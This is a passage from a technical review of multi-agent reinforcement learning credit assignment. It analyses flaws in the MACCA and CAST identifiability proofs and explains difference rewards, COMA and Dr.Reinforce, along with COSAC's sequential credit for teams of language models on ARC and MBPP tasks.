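In a game with a single decision, this shift is harmless because $g(s)$ is the same whatever the agents do next. Over several steps, it can be harmful. Suppose $g$ is 1 when a door is open and 0 when it is closed. Agent 1 gains a point for every step the door is open and agent 2 loses one, so agent 1 will try to keep it open and agent 2 will try to close it, even though the door makes no difference to the team. If both masks already include the door for some other reason, the sparsity penalty does not discourage the shift.

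One kind of shift, potential shaping, is safe. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 1999 proof that this leaves an agent's optimal policies unchanged. The door bonus does not have this form, because the agent collects it at every step instead of once for opening the door.

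These examples also show that the additive assumption in MACCA restricts little by itself. An individual reward may depend on everything the team does, so any team reward can be written as a sum of individual rewards. If the team scores only when two agents attack together, agent 1's reward can be $A_1A_2$ and agent 2's can be zero. The assumption restricts the team reward only when there are limits on what each individual reward may depend on.

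### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof writes each individual reward as a weighted sum of features, $r^i = W^\top \phi(s,a,i) + \varepsilon_i$, and adds these up over the agents:

$$R = W^\top \sum_{i=1}^N \phi(s,a,i) + \sum_{i=1}^N \varepsilon_i$$

It then finds $W$ by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. This problem has a unique closed-form solution, from which Wang and colleagues infer that $W$, the masks and the individual rewards are identifiable.

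But ridge regression has a unique solution whatever the data are like, because its penalty breaks ties. The two robots show how. Let the features give each robot its own weight on each action, so that $w_{ij}$ is the weight of action $j$ in robot $i$'s reward. The data determine only two totals:

$$w_{11} + w_{21} = 1, \qquad w_{12} + w_{22} = 1$$

Putting all the weight for robot 1's action into its own reward adds $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$ to the penalty. Dividing it equally between the two robots' rewards adds only $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Ridge regression therefore splits the weight for each action equally (with slightly smaller weights if the penalty is not negligible). With $N$ agents and features of this kind, the unique solution gives every agent the predicted team reward divided by $N$, so the agents still share the reward that the method was supposed to split.

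Other features would give other unique solutions. If the features let each robot's reward depend only on its own action, regression would find the correct split in this example, but the choice of features would determine that split, not the data.

The last step of the proof finds the masks using conditional independence among the states, the actions and the team reward. Tests on these variables can show that $A_1$ affects the team reward, but not whether the effect passes through $r^1$ or $r^2$, because the data contain neither. The argument also does not fully support the version of MACCA that performed best, which uses a separate graph for every step. Independence is a property of many samples taken together, so it cannot establish a graph for each step.

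### What would make the split unique

Several extra restrictions would exclude some or all of the wrong splits. All of them still need enough independent variation in the data.

| Added restriction | What can still move between agents | Does MACCA's proof use it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's reward depends on the joint state and its own action only | Any function of the state | No |
| An agent's reward depends on its own state and own action only | Constants, and anything that appears in both agents' states | Stated in passing, but the regression uses the joint state and action |
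| As in the first row, and a default action earns each agent a known reward in every state | Nothing | No |
| All agents have the same reward function of their own state and action, and these vary independently | Nothing | No, because $f$ depends on the agent's number |

The restriction in the second row appears in the proof, where arrows into an agent's reward come only from that agent's own state and action. This would rule out the swapped and reversed splits. But it contradicts the model in the main text, whose masks cover the whole team, and the networks in the experiments take the whole joint state and action as input.

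Even this restriction would not be enough in Cooperative Navigation. Each agent's state includes its position relative to the others, so either agent 1's state or agent 2's gives the distance between them. A penalty for their collision could therefore be in agent 1's reward, in agent 2's, or split between the two.

*COSAC* (2026) fits the team reward as a sum of terms, one per agent, each depending only on that agent's own action. This is enough to compare an agent's actions with each other.

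MACCA's scores still stand. With an equal split, every agent would have learned from a scaled-down team reward and presumably scored close to plain OMAR's 44.7. The training must have found much better splits than that, but the proposition does not explain why. The networks' starting values may matter, or the use of one reward network for all agents, which might push their reward functions to be similar. Wang and colleagues had the true individual rewards for the particle worlds but compared only the resulting scores. The obvious next test would be to compare the fitted rewards with the true ones. Another would be to give each agent a teammate's fitted rewards and see whether performance falls sharply.

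### When the correct split makes agents selfish

Each agent in MACCA learns to maximise its own individual reward. Even if the method recovers the true individual rewards, maximising them separately is not always good for the team.

Suppose agent 1 can either carry a box, which earns it 1, or hold a door open, which earns it nothing but lets agent 2 carry three boxes a moment later. The team gets 3 if agent 1 holds the door and 1 if it doesn't. If agent 1 learns from the team reward, it has a reason to hold the door. If it learns from its own correct reward, it will carry the box, and the team will lose two points. The split correctly credits each agent for the boxes it carried but leaves out agent 1's effect on how many agent 2 could carry.

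The food-gathering experiments with dependence graphs showed a similar problem. Agents did much worse when they received only their own rewards than when they also received those of teammates they could influence. Offline algorithms may partly hide the problem because they keep policies close to the recorded behaviour. If the expert in the dataset held the door, the algorithm pushes the learner somewhat towards holding it too.

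### Splitting over time as well

Many tasks give a single reward at the end of an episode, so a learning method has to divide credit among steps as well as agents. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, CAST, in *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Four of these researchers also worked on MACCA. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* had already applied a causal model to delayed rewards for a single agent.

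CAST also drops the requirement that individual rewards simply add up. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a medic whose support is essential to the attackers' success, a contribution that a plain sum does not naturally capture. Their model has three layers:

$$r^i_t = f^i\bigl(C^i\odot s_t,\; a^i_t,\; \varepsilon_{i,t}\bigr), \qquad R_t = \sum_{i=1}^N g^i(r^1_t,\dots,r^N_t), \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^T R_t$$

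$G$ is the return, the only reward recorded for the episode. The full model discounts later rewards, but Zhang and colleagues ignore the discount when they fit the sum. $C^i$ is a causal mask over the joint state. An agent's individual reward depends on its own action but not on its teammates' actions, which is an improvement on MACCA.

The functions $g^i$ turn the $N$ individual rewards into $N$ transformed rewards, and the transformed rewards add up to the team reward. The mixture must be invertible, meaning that the full list of transformed rewards determines the full list of individual ones. For instance, a medic with individual reward $r^1$ could multiply an attacker's $r^2$:

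$$g^1 = r^1, \qquad g^2 = r^2 e^{r^1}$$

We can calculate $r^1$ and then $r^2$ from $g^1$ and $g^2$, so this mixture qualifies. The additive model is the special case in which $g$ leaves its inputs unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the particle worlds and variants of them, though their extended abstract for the AAMAS conference contains no scores. They also state that if the mixture is invertible and the Markov and faithfulness conditions hold, the masks can be identified from the data, as can the individual rewards up to an invertible transformation of each, such as a logarithm.

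### One number cannot reveal the mixture

The restriction to an agent's own action blocks the swapped split, but functions of the state can still move. Let $S$ be a part of the state, such as whether the boxes are close to the exit, and let the team reward be $R = A_1 + A_2 + S$. With no transformation at all, CAST permits both of these models:

$$\text{model A: } r^1 = A_1 + S,\; r^2 = A_2 \qquad\qquad \text{model B: } r^1 = A_1,\; r^2 = A_2 + S$$

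Models A and B produce the same team reward at every step and the same return in every episode. Only agent 1's mask includes $S$ in model A, and only agent 2's does in model B, so the data do not identify the masks. The two models' individual rewards are not transformations of each other either. If agent 1 idles in two episodes and $S$ is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, model A gives it a different reward in each and model B gives it the same reward in both. The example meets every condition in the proposition, so a proof would need a further condition to exclude it, such as a default action with a known reward.

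Zhang and colleagues sketch their proof in two steps. The first recovers the transformed rewards from the data. The second recovers the individual rewards from the transformed ones, using results on nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating hidden sources that have been mixed.

The second step has a sound basis in the literature under the right conditions. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) notes that nonlinear ICA is not identifiable in general, but that suitable side information makes it identifiable up to certain equivalences. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), on which CAST draws, requires the sources to be independent given an observed extra variable and the mixing function to be injective, meaning that different sources always produce different observations.

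CAST does not satisfy this last condition with the data it has. The mixture of individual rewards into transformed rewards is invertible, but the log contains only the sum of the transformed rewards, totaled over all steps. A total of 5 could come from 5 and 0, or from 2 and 3. The first step of the proof therefore has to separate a sum into its parts. MACCA's proof failed to solve this same problem, and models A and B show that the stated conditions do not solve it.

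Invertibility is a surprisingly weak requirement when only the sum is on record. Take the team that scores only when agents 1 and 2 both attack, and let each individual reward equal the agent's own action. The transformed rewards could be

$$g^1 = A_1 + 2A_2, \qquad g^2 = A_1A_2 - A_1 - 2A_2$$

The first of these rewards has a different value for each of the four joint actions, so the mixture is invertible, and the rewards sum to $A_1A_2$ as required. CAST can therefore represent joint success, an advantage over an additive model with one term per action, which cannot. But the same construction works for any reward that depends on a finite number of joint actions, so the invertibility condition excludes very little.

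Splitting the return over time adds another ambiguity, which may be less serious. Suppose a robot starts and ends every recorded episode at its dock. A bonus of 1 for leaving the dock and a penalty of 1 for returning cancel out in every episode, so the fitted rewards match the returns equally well with or without them. Without discounting, adding them is potential shaping, which doesn't change the robot's best policy as long as every episode must still end at the dock.

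### The trouble with monotone transformations

Zhang and colleagues claim to recover only a transformed version of each individual reward. This transformation could be decreasing, which would give an agent its highest reward for its worst behaviour, so they assume it is increasing. Their Proposition 2.2 states that optimising a policy with the transformed rewards is then equivalent to optimising it with the true ones.

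This is correct when an agent makes one decision and each action has a certain reward, because an increasing transformation keeps the rewards in the same order. It fails as soon as rewards are random. An even gamble on 0 or 4 is worth 2 on average, which is better than a sure 1.5. Taking square roots is an increasing and invertible transformation of these rewards. Afterwards the gamble is worth

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{0} + \tfrac12\sqrt{4} = 1$$

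and the sure reward is worth $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$. The best choice has changed. CAST's own model includes random noise in the individual rewards, so gambles like this are within its scope.

Randomness isn't even necessary, because agents add up rewards over time. Rewards of 0 and then 4 total 4, while two rewards of 1.5 total 3. After taking square roots, the totals are 2 and about 2.45, and again the worse plan wins. (The logarithm, which Zhang and colleagues offer as an example, has the additional problem that it is undefined for zero and for penalties.)

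A much smaller class of transformations is safe. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number scales every expected total equally, so it never changes the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats this scaling as a special case of monotonic transformations. Adding a constant at each step is also safe if all episodes have the same length, but if agents can end an episode early, a bonus for every step encourages them to prolong it. CAST would therefore need to identify individual rewards up to these safe transformations, which is considerably more than its first proposition guarantees.

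Another approach requires only that the fitted individual rewards lead to good team behaviour, even if they don't match the true ones. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that credit assignment must preserve the environment's optimal policy, and that making the individual rewards add up to the team reward guarantees this only under certain conditions. They designed their method, which also divides rewards over time and agents, to keep the optimal policy even when the learned reward model is inaccurate.

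## Comparing an action with its alternatives through a learned model

An agent can learn to help its team if it knows whether the team would have received more or less reward had it acted differently. It doesn't need to know its own share of the reward. If the reward function is known, the agent can calculate the difference by subtracting the reward for the alternative action from the reward the team received. Otherwise, a learned model has to estimate the reward for the alternative action.

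### Difference rewards and aristocrat utility

The difference reward compares the team reward with what the team would have received if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$ and everyone else had acted as they did:

$$D_i = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - R\bigl(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},c_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is the actions of all agents except $i$. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer (2001) call this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film, because the default can be a "null" action equivalent to removing the agent. The subtracted term does not depend on agent $i$'s action, so any change in that action that raises $D_i$ raises the team reward by the same amount.

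The team reward also has this property, but in a large team an agent can hardly detect its own effect on the reward. Wolpert and Tumer compare the team reward to stock options, which give every employee a reason to help the company but work better in small companies, where employees can see their work have some effect on the share price.

Their aristocrat utility replaces the default action with an average over the agent's own policy:

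$$U_i = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, R\bigl(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},b)\bigr)$$

Under some approximations, this utility has the best signal-to-noise ratio of all utilities that subtract from the team reward a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

In the attack example, agents 1 and 2 each attack with probability 1/2, agent 3 copies agent 1, and the team scores if agents 1 and 2 both attack. When all three attack, the credits are:

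| Signal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference reward, default "hold back" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference reward, default "attack" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aristocrat utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without agent 1's attack, the reward would be 0, so agent 1's difference reward with the default "hold back" is $1 - 0 = 1$. Its aristocrat utility is $1 - (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0) = 0.5$. Agent 3 gets 0 from every comparison because its action does not affect the reward.

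The choice of default action changes the numbers but not which action the agent prefers. While agent 2 attacks, agent 1 gains 1 by attacking instead of holding back, whichever row of the table it learns from. The default does matter to someone who reads the numbers as credit, because with "attack" as the default, every agent gets zero credit for a perfect attack.

Aristocrat utility is also a poor measure of who earned a reward once the agents are well trained. If agent 1 attacks 99% of the time, its attack gets a credit of only $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, although the team needs the attack as much as before. The utility measures how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour, so a reliable agent gets little credit for the good actions it usually takes.

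Wolpert and Tumer also found a practical difficulty. Aristocrat utility depends on the agent's policy, so an agent that starts to maximise it changes its policy and is then maximising the wrong function. They often preferred a fixed default for this reason.

### Why subtracting a baseline is harmless

Policy gradient methods avoid this difficulty. They adjust the parameters $\theta_i$ of a policy directly, making an action more probable in proportion to the return $G$ that followed it. The expected update is

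$$g_i = E\bigl[G\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\bigr]$$

Now subtract a baseline $b$ from the return. Suppose that $b$ does not depend on $a_i$, and that agent $i$'s teammates choose without seeing $a_i$. With everything except $a_i$ held fixed, the baseline contributes

$$-\,b\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = -\,b\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = -\,b\,\nabla_{\theta_i} 1 = 0$$

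A policy's action probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. For a policy that attacks with probability $p$, $\nabla\log\pi$ with respect to $p$ is $1/p$ after an attack and $-1/(1-p)$ after holding back. Multiplying each by the probability of its action gives 1 and −1, which still sum to zero when both are multiplied by the same constant.

In a one-step game, the team reward, the difference reward and the aristocrat utility all push an agent in the same direction on average, but the last two are counterfactual signals with less noise, so the agent can learn the same thing from less data. Suppose agent 3 ignores agent 1 and picks its action by flipping a coin. With the team reward, each win reinforces whatever agent 3 happened to do, and these pushes cancel only over many episodes. The other two signals give agent 3 exactly 0 every time.

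The condition on the baseline is easy to violate by accident. If agent 3 copies agent 1, agent 3's action depends on agent 1's, so a baseline for agent 1 that includes agent 3's action is no longer guaranteed to cancel.

### COMA

Difference rewards require a known reward function or a simulator that can return to a recorded state, with a separate simulation for each agent. StarCraft offers neither. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, therefore had a critic supply the missing numbers. A critic is a learned model that predicts future reward from a state and actions. Their method, COMA, gives agent $i$ the counterfactual advantage

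$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b}\pi_i(b \mid h_i)\,Q\bigl(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},b)\bigr)$$

This is the aristocrat utility with the predicted return $Q$ in place of the immediate reward, so it includes delayed effects. Only the training algorithm needs the critic.

COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each action of the agent in question, so one pass through the network gives all the values in the formula. For five agents with ten actions each, the critic needs ten outputs, while a network with one output per joint action would need $10^5$.

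Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four StarCraft maps where units could see only as far as they could shoot, with 35 trials per method. The most informative comparison is with a version that has the same kind of central critic but subtracts a learned state value shared by all agents. The table gives mean win rates.

| Map | Independent critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
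| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 58% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 19% | 39% | 47% |

The central critic accounted for most of the improvement over independent learning, and the counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points. With a perfect critic, both baselines would leave the expected update unchanged, so this gain must come from less noise or from a difference in how the critic's errors affect the update. On the last map, a hand-coded rule that moves units into range and concentrates their fire still won 63% of games, compared with 47% for the average COMA team.

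### What COMA's "counterfactual" is

In causal terms, $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the expected return from forcing the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and letting all agents follow their policies afterwards. COMA's advantage is therefore an average effect of an intervention, given the state and the teammates' current actions. Zeng and colleagues use the term "conditional average treatment effect" for effects like this one, which are averaged within a subgroup.

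*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a strict counterfactual keeps the noise of the recorded episode, so any difference in return comes from the action alone. COMA does not infer that noise, so in the guessing game with a hidden coin, it gives every guess a credit of 0 instead of 1 or −1.

A learner loses nothing in expectation by using the average effect instead of individual effects, because individual effects average out to it, as *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. COMA also avoids the untestable assumptions about noise that a strict counterfactual needs.

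LEICA, a method in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also compares an action with the agent's own average choice, but its predictor averages over what teammates usually do instead of holding their actions fixed. In the attack example, applying this kind of baseline to the reward would give agent 1's attack a credit of $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ whatever agent 2 did. COMA's formula gives it 0.5 when agent 2 attacks and 0 when agent 2 holds back.

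The critic learns these effects from play, so confounding and overlap matter here too. COMA's critic received the global state and the agent's current observation but not the agents' histories, so a shared memory that isn't reflected in the state could still confound its estimates.

Poor overlap is a bigger worry. COMA reduces its exploration during training until an agent with ten actions may take a disfavoured one as rarely as once in 500 steps. The advantage formula still includes a value for that action combined with its teammates' current actions, and the learned model will have to extrapolate much of that value.

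### Learning the reward instead of the return

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argue that $Q$ is an unnecessarily hard thing to learn. Its training targets include the critic's own later predictions, and they move whenever the policies change. The reward function stays the same, and learning it is ordinary regression on observed rewards. Their method Dr.Reinforce uses the exact reward function. Dr.ReinforceR fits a network $R_\psi(s,\mathbf{a})$ and computes

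$$\Delta_i = r - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\,R_\psi\bigl(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},b)\bigr)$$

at every step, with $h_i$ here being the full state, which all agents see. The agent learns from the discounted sum of these differences from the current step onwards.

The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it subtracts | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | The reward after a default action | The reward function or a resettable simulator; a sensible default action |
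| Aristocrat utility | The average reward over the agent's policy | The reward function or a resettable simulator; the policy |
| COMA | The average predicted return over the agent's policy | A critic that is accurate for joint actions, including rare ones; the policy |
| Dr.ReinforceR | The average predicted reward over the agent's policy, at every step | A reward model that is accurate for joint actions, including rare ones; the policy |

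Castellini and colleagues tested the approach on 10 × 10 grids, with 10 runs per setting. In one game, rovers spread out over landmarks, and in the other, predators keep a randomly moving prey in sight. With three rovers, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies. Both struggled with larger teams of rovers, though Dr.ReinforceR still did better than COMA. In the predator game, Dr.ReinforceR did nearly as well as the exact version. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than even independent learners.

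COMA also performed worse there than a plain central critic without the counterfactual baseline, the reverse of the StarCraft result. Castellini and colleagues attribute this to the critic, because COMA uses its estimates for every alternative action, so a bad critic harms COMA more than a method that needs only one value. They compared predictions with true values, both on states and actions from actual play and on a uniform sample of all states and actions. COMA's critic mostly overestimated returns in the rover game and underestimated them in the predator game. The reward network was more accurate overall, but its errors on the uniform sample grew with the number of rovers, which fits its weaker results in that game.

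The paper also claims too much in Lemma 1, which states that the summed baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The proof moves the whole baseline outside the sum over the agent's current actions, but the baseline includes rewards in later states, and the current action influences which states those are. The cancellation is therefore valid only for the current step.

The earlier door example shows the problem. Agent 1 either carries one box or holds the door so that agent 2 can carry three at the next step. Suppose agent 1 chooses each action with probability 1/2, and its actions from the second step onward don't affect the reward.

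| Agent 1's choice | Team return | Sum of differences (Dr.Reinforce) | COMA's advantage with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a box | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Holds the door | 3 | −0.5 | 1 |

At the second step, the three boxes appear in both the reward and the baseline, so they cancel, and the agent that made them possible gets no credit. Dr.Reinforce therefore trains agent 1 to carry the box even with an exact reward function. COMA computes its baseline only for the current state and includes future rewards through $Q$, so its updates favor the right action. In the rover game, almost every move changes the reward, which may be why this weakness did not appear there.

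### Agents that act in turn

Teams of language models often work in sequence. For example, a planner writes a plan, a programmer reads it and writes code, and a reviewer reads both. A critic for such a team would have to estimate the value of combinations of long texts. It also makes little sense to hold the later agents' outputs fixed while changing the plan, because those agents wrote them in response to the plan.

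*COSAC*, short for counterfactual sequential credit assignment, adapts the aristocrat utility to $K$ agents that act in a fixed order, each seeing what the earlier ones did. It has no critic, and it covers one pass through the team per task, without an environment state that changes between steps. Write $a_{<k}$ for the actions before agent $k$'s and $a_{\le k}$ for those up to and including it. The sequential aristocrat utility is $R - E[R \mid a_{<k}]$, and the credit that agent $k$ learns from is its average over what later agents may do:

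$$A_k = E[R \mid a_{\le k}] - E[R \mid a_{<k}]$$

This is how much the expected team reward changed when agent $k$ made its choice. An agent's choice depends only on the task and the actions it has seen, so holding both fixed removes any confounding, and these conditional averages equal the effects of interventions. A theorem in the paper shows that, among baselines that depend only on the earlier actions, this one gives the smallest expected squared credit once the later agents' choices are averaged out.

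Suppose the three agents in the attack example act in the order 1, 2, 3, and agent 2 ignores what it sees. The expected reward is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after agent 1 attacks, 1 after agent 2 attacks, and still 1 after agent 3 attacks, so the agents' credits are 0.25, 0.5 and 0. These add up to 0.75, which is the actual reward minus the reward expected at the start. The credits also depend on the order, since agent 2 gets twice as much as agent 1 only because it moved later, although the team needed both attacks equally.

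The credits would be the same if the reward depended on agent 3's attack instead of agent 1's. Agent 1's attack would still raise the expected reward because agent 3 always copies it, and agent 3 would get 0 because it never does anything but copy. Both rules fit the recorded play equally well, but this doesn't affect the sequential credit, which only compares actions that the current policies might take. Difference rewards with the default "hold back" would change from 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 1 and 1.

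### Fitting the reward and simulating the rest

The expected rewards in the formula are unknown, so COSAC estimates them with a simple model of the reward, a sum of one term per agent:

$$\hat f(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\varphi_k(a_k), \qquad \hat\varphi = (\lambda I + \Psi^\top\Psi)^{-1}\Psi^\top r$$

Each row of $\Psi$ uses ones and zeros to mark which action each agent took in one run of the team, and $r$ lists the rewards. The second formula is ridge regression with penalty weight $\lambda$. Constants can still move between the agents' terms, as with any additive split, but they cancel when the method compares an agent's actions.

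With this model, the terms of earlier agents are the same in both halves of $A_k$ and cancel. What remains is

$$\hat A_k = \underbrace{\hat\varphi_k(a_k) - E[\hat\varphi_k \mid a_{<k}]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\bigl(E[\hat\varphi_j \mid a_{\le k}] - E[\hat\varphi_j \mid a_{<k}]\bigr)}_{\text{indirect effect}}$$

The direct effect is the difference between agent $k$'s own term and its usual value. The indirect effect is the change in later agents' terms caused by those agents reacting to agent $k$'s action.

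For example, let the reward be the number of attacks by agents 2 and 3, with agent 3 copying agent 1 as before. Agent 1's attack is worth 0.5 by the exact formula, all of it through agent 3. The regression cannot separate agent 1's action from its copy, so it gives each half the weight. Agent 1 then gets a direct effect of 0.25 and an indirect effect of 0.25, which add up to the correct total even though the direct effect should be 0.

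One round of training works like this:

1. Run the team $N$ times with its current policies, and record the actions and rewards.
2. Fit the reward model with a single regression.
3. Start with agent 1. For each recorded run, keep the actions up to and including its own, have the later agents' policies generate $L$ continuations, and score them with the reward model.
4. Repeat this with the agent's own action redrawn from its policy as well. The difference between the two average scores is the agent's credit.
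5. Update the agent's policy with these credits, then do the same for the next agent.

The continuations take computing time but require no further rewards, which matters when scoring a run means executing code or consulting a human. C3, a rival method, actually re-runs the team and needs a new reward each time. COSAC also updates the agents in order. When agent $k$'s turn comes, only the agents before it have changed, and the credit takes their recorded actions as given. Agent $k$ and its successors still have the policies that produced the data, so COSAC does not have to reweight old runs to estimate the credit.

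### Where the additive model goes wrong

Take agents 1 and 2 alone, with a reward of 1 if both attack. Each attacks half the time, and the best additive fit is $-\tfrac14+\tfrac12A_1+\tfrac12A_2$. Agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and then attacks:

| Agent 1's choice | Exact credit for agent 2's attack | Credit from the additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ | $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$ |
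| Holds back | $0 - 0 = 0$ | $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$ |

The additive credit is correct on average but wrong in both cases. A useless attack, made after agent 1 has held back, gets as much credit as one that wins the game. The last agent's term never depends on what came before, so the fitted credit always ranks that agent's actions in the same order, and the agent cannot learn to adapt to its teammates from a single fit. Adding a term for the pair, $A_1A_2$, would make the fit and both credits exact.

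The bias bound in *COSAC* describes this kind of error. Let $\varepsilon(\mathbf{a}) = \hat f(\mathbf{a}) - E[R \mid \mathbf{a}]$ be the model's error. The bias of agent $k$'s credit is at most

$$E[\delta_k] + \lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty\, d_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the most that $\varepsilon$ can change when only agent $k$'s action changes, $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error for any joint action, and $d_k$ measures how far agent $k$ can shift the later agents' behaviour. To get $d_k$, switch agent $k$ from one action to another, add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of everything the later agents might do, and take the largest such total. The second part of the bound therefore grows when later agents react strongly to agent $k$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is −0.25 when the two agents act alike and 0.25 when they differ, so $\delta_2 = 0.5$. Agent 2 has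 no successors, which leaves a bound of 0.5 for an actual bias of 0.25.

The variance bound, with $m = K-k$ later agents, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_k \mid \Psi) \le \frac{2(1+m)R_{\max}^2}{\lambda + N\hat\kappa^+} + \frac{4m^2B^2}{L}$$

The first term comes from noise in the rewards. It shrinks with more runs and with a larger $\hat\kappa^+$, which measures how well the recorded actions cover the possibilities. The second term comes from sampling continuations and shrinks as $L$ grows. $B$ limits the size of the fitted terms, and $R_{\max}$ limits the size of the reward. The second term vanishes for the last agent, where $m$ is 0, but $m^2$ is 225 for the first of 16 agents, so early agents may need many continuations. The bound assumes fresh continuations for every agent, but the algorithm reuses each agent's continuations for the next one to save time, so the bound does not strictly cover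 the algorithm as run.

### Tests with known credits

The first tests of COSAC used artificial games with four actions per agent and known reward functions, so each agent's exact credit could be calculated. They compared COSAC with MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the same credit based on the team reward, and with HA-GRPO, which also reweights old runs to correct for earlier agents' updates. With 16 agents and an additive reward, COSAC's mean squared error was 30 times smaller than MA-GRPO's and 46 times smaller than HA-GRPO's. Interactions between agents increased COSAC's error, but it was still the most accurate method.

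The gain in learning was much smaller. Regret here is how far the team's reward during training falls short of the best possible. The averages cover several interaction strengths and 300 random seeds per setting.

| Agents | MA-GRPO | HA-GRPO | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.102 |

COSAC's regret was 18% lower than MA-GRPO's with 10 agents but slightly higher with two, as one would expect from the baseline argument. Shared credit is noisy but has the correct direction on average, so a learner with enough runs learns much of what it would have learned from precise credit.

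Leaving out the indirect effect made no difference or helped slightly when later agents had no particular tendency to follow earlier ones, but the full method was clearly better when later agents mostly copied earlier ones.

A second game tested interactions between the agents' actions. Two agents each pick one of four numbers, and the team gets a reward of 1 if both numbers are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise. A sum with a separate term for each agent's action cannot represent this reward. The researchers fitted the reward model with and without a term for every pair of actions.

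| Measure | One term per agent | With pair terms | MA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of agent 2's credit | 1.742 | 0.643 | – |
| Regret, even-odd reward | 0.144 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Regret, additive reward | 0.160 | 0.183 | 0.215 |

Without pair terms, COSAC did worse than simply sharing the reward. It did better with them, but the extra terms were a disadvantage when the reward was additive, because the same data had to determine more weights. Ten agents with four actions each have 40 single-agent terms and 720 pair terms. Someone has to judge in advance which interactions matter, so the method still requires knowledge of the reward's structure.

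### Teams of language models

The first language-model test used ten multiple-choice school science questions from the ARC dataset. Four small models answered in turn, each given the reasoning and answers of the models before it. The table shows the average reward over training for three versions of the team reward, with standard errors of about 0.01 to 0.03.

| Team reward | MA-GRPO | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
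| Agreement on the correct answer | 0.663 | 0.721 |
| Equal mixture | 0.689 | 0.747 |
| Share of agents that are correct | 0.738 | 0.757 |

COSAC had its largest lead, 17% less regret, when agreement counted. When only individual correctness counted, MA-GRPO's final reward was slightly higher, at 0.922 compared with 0.903. Each team trained repeatedly on a single question, so these figures measure how fast it learned that question, not whether it became better at science.

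In one recorded run, four agents answered a question about which of four materials would spread out to fill a larger container. The first and last agents correctly chose air, and the two in between chose water. MA-GRPO gave all four a credit of −0.016. COSAC gave them 0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and 0.138, positive for the correct agents and negative for the others. But the first agent stated in its explanation that only a solid expands to fill a space. COSAC groups outputs by the chosen letter, so it rewarded this agent for the correct letter despite the false explanation.

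The second test used ten short Python tasks from MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked in sequence, and the reward was the share of unit tests that the final program passed. Free text has no fixed list of actions, so the researchers sorted each agent's outputs into four to eight groups of similar texts and fitted terms for the groups and for pairs of groups.

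Averaged over training, COSAC's reward was 0.948 and MA-GRPO's was 0.867, a 61% reduction in regret. This result is fragile. One task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the mean gain, with COSAC averaging a reward of 0.964 and MA-GRPO 0.305. Without that task, the reduction in regret is 24%. Across all ten tasks, COSAC did better on four, worse on four and the same on two. The difference in average reward had a p-value of 0.051, from a test that treats the three runs of each task as independent. Both methods ended with the same reward in 22 of the 30 pairs of runs.

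COSAC also trained with four times MA-GRPO's learning rate. The researchers chose the higher rate because COSAC's credits were about a quarter as large, which is reasonable, but they did not report results for MA-GRPO at that rate. Some of COSAC's faster learning may therefore come from larger steps rather than better credit.

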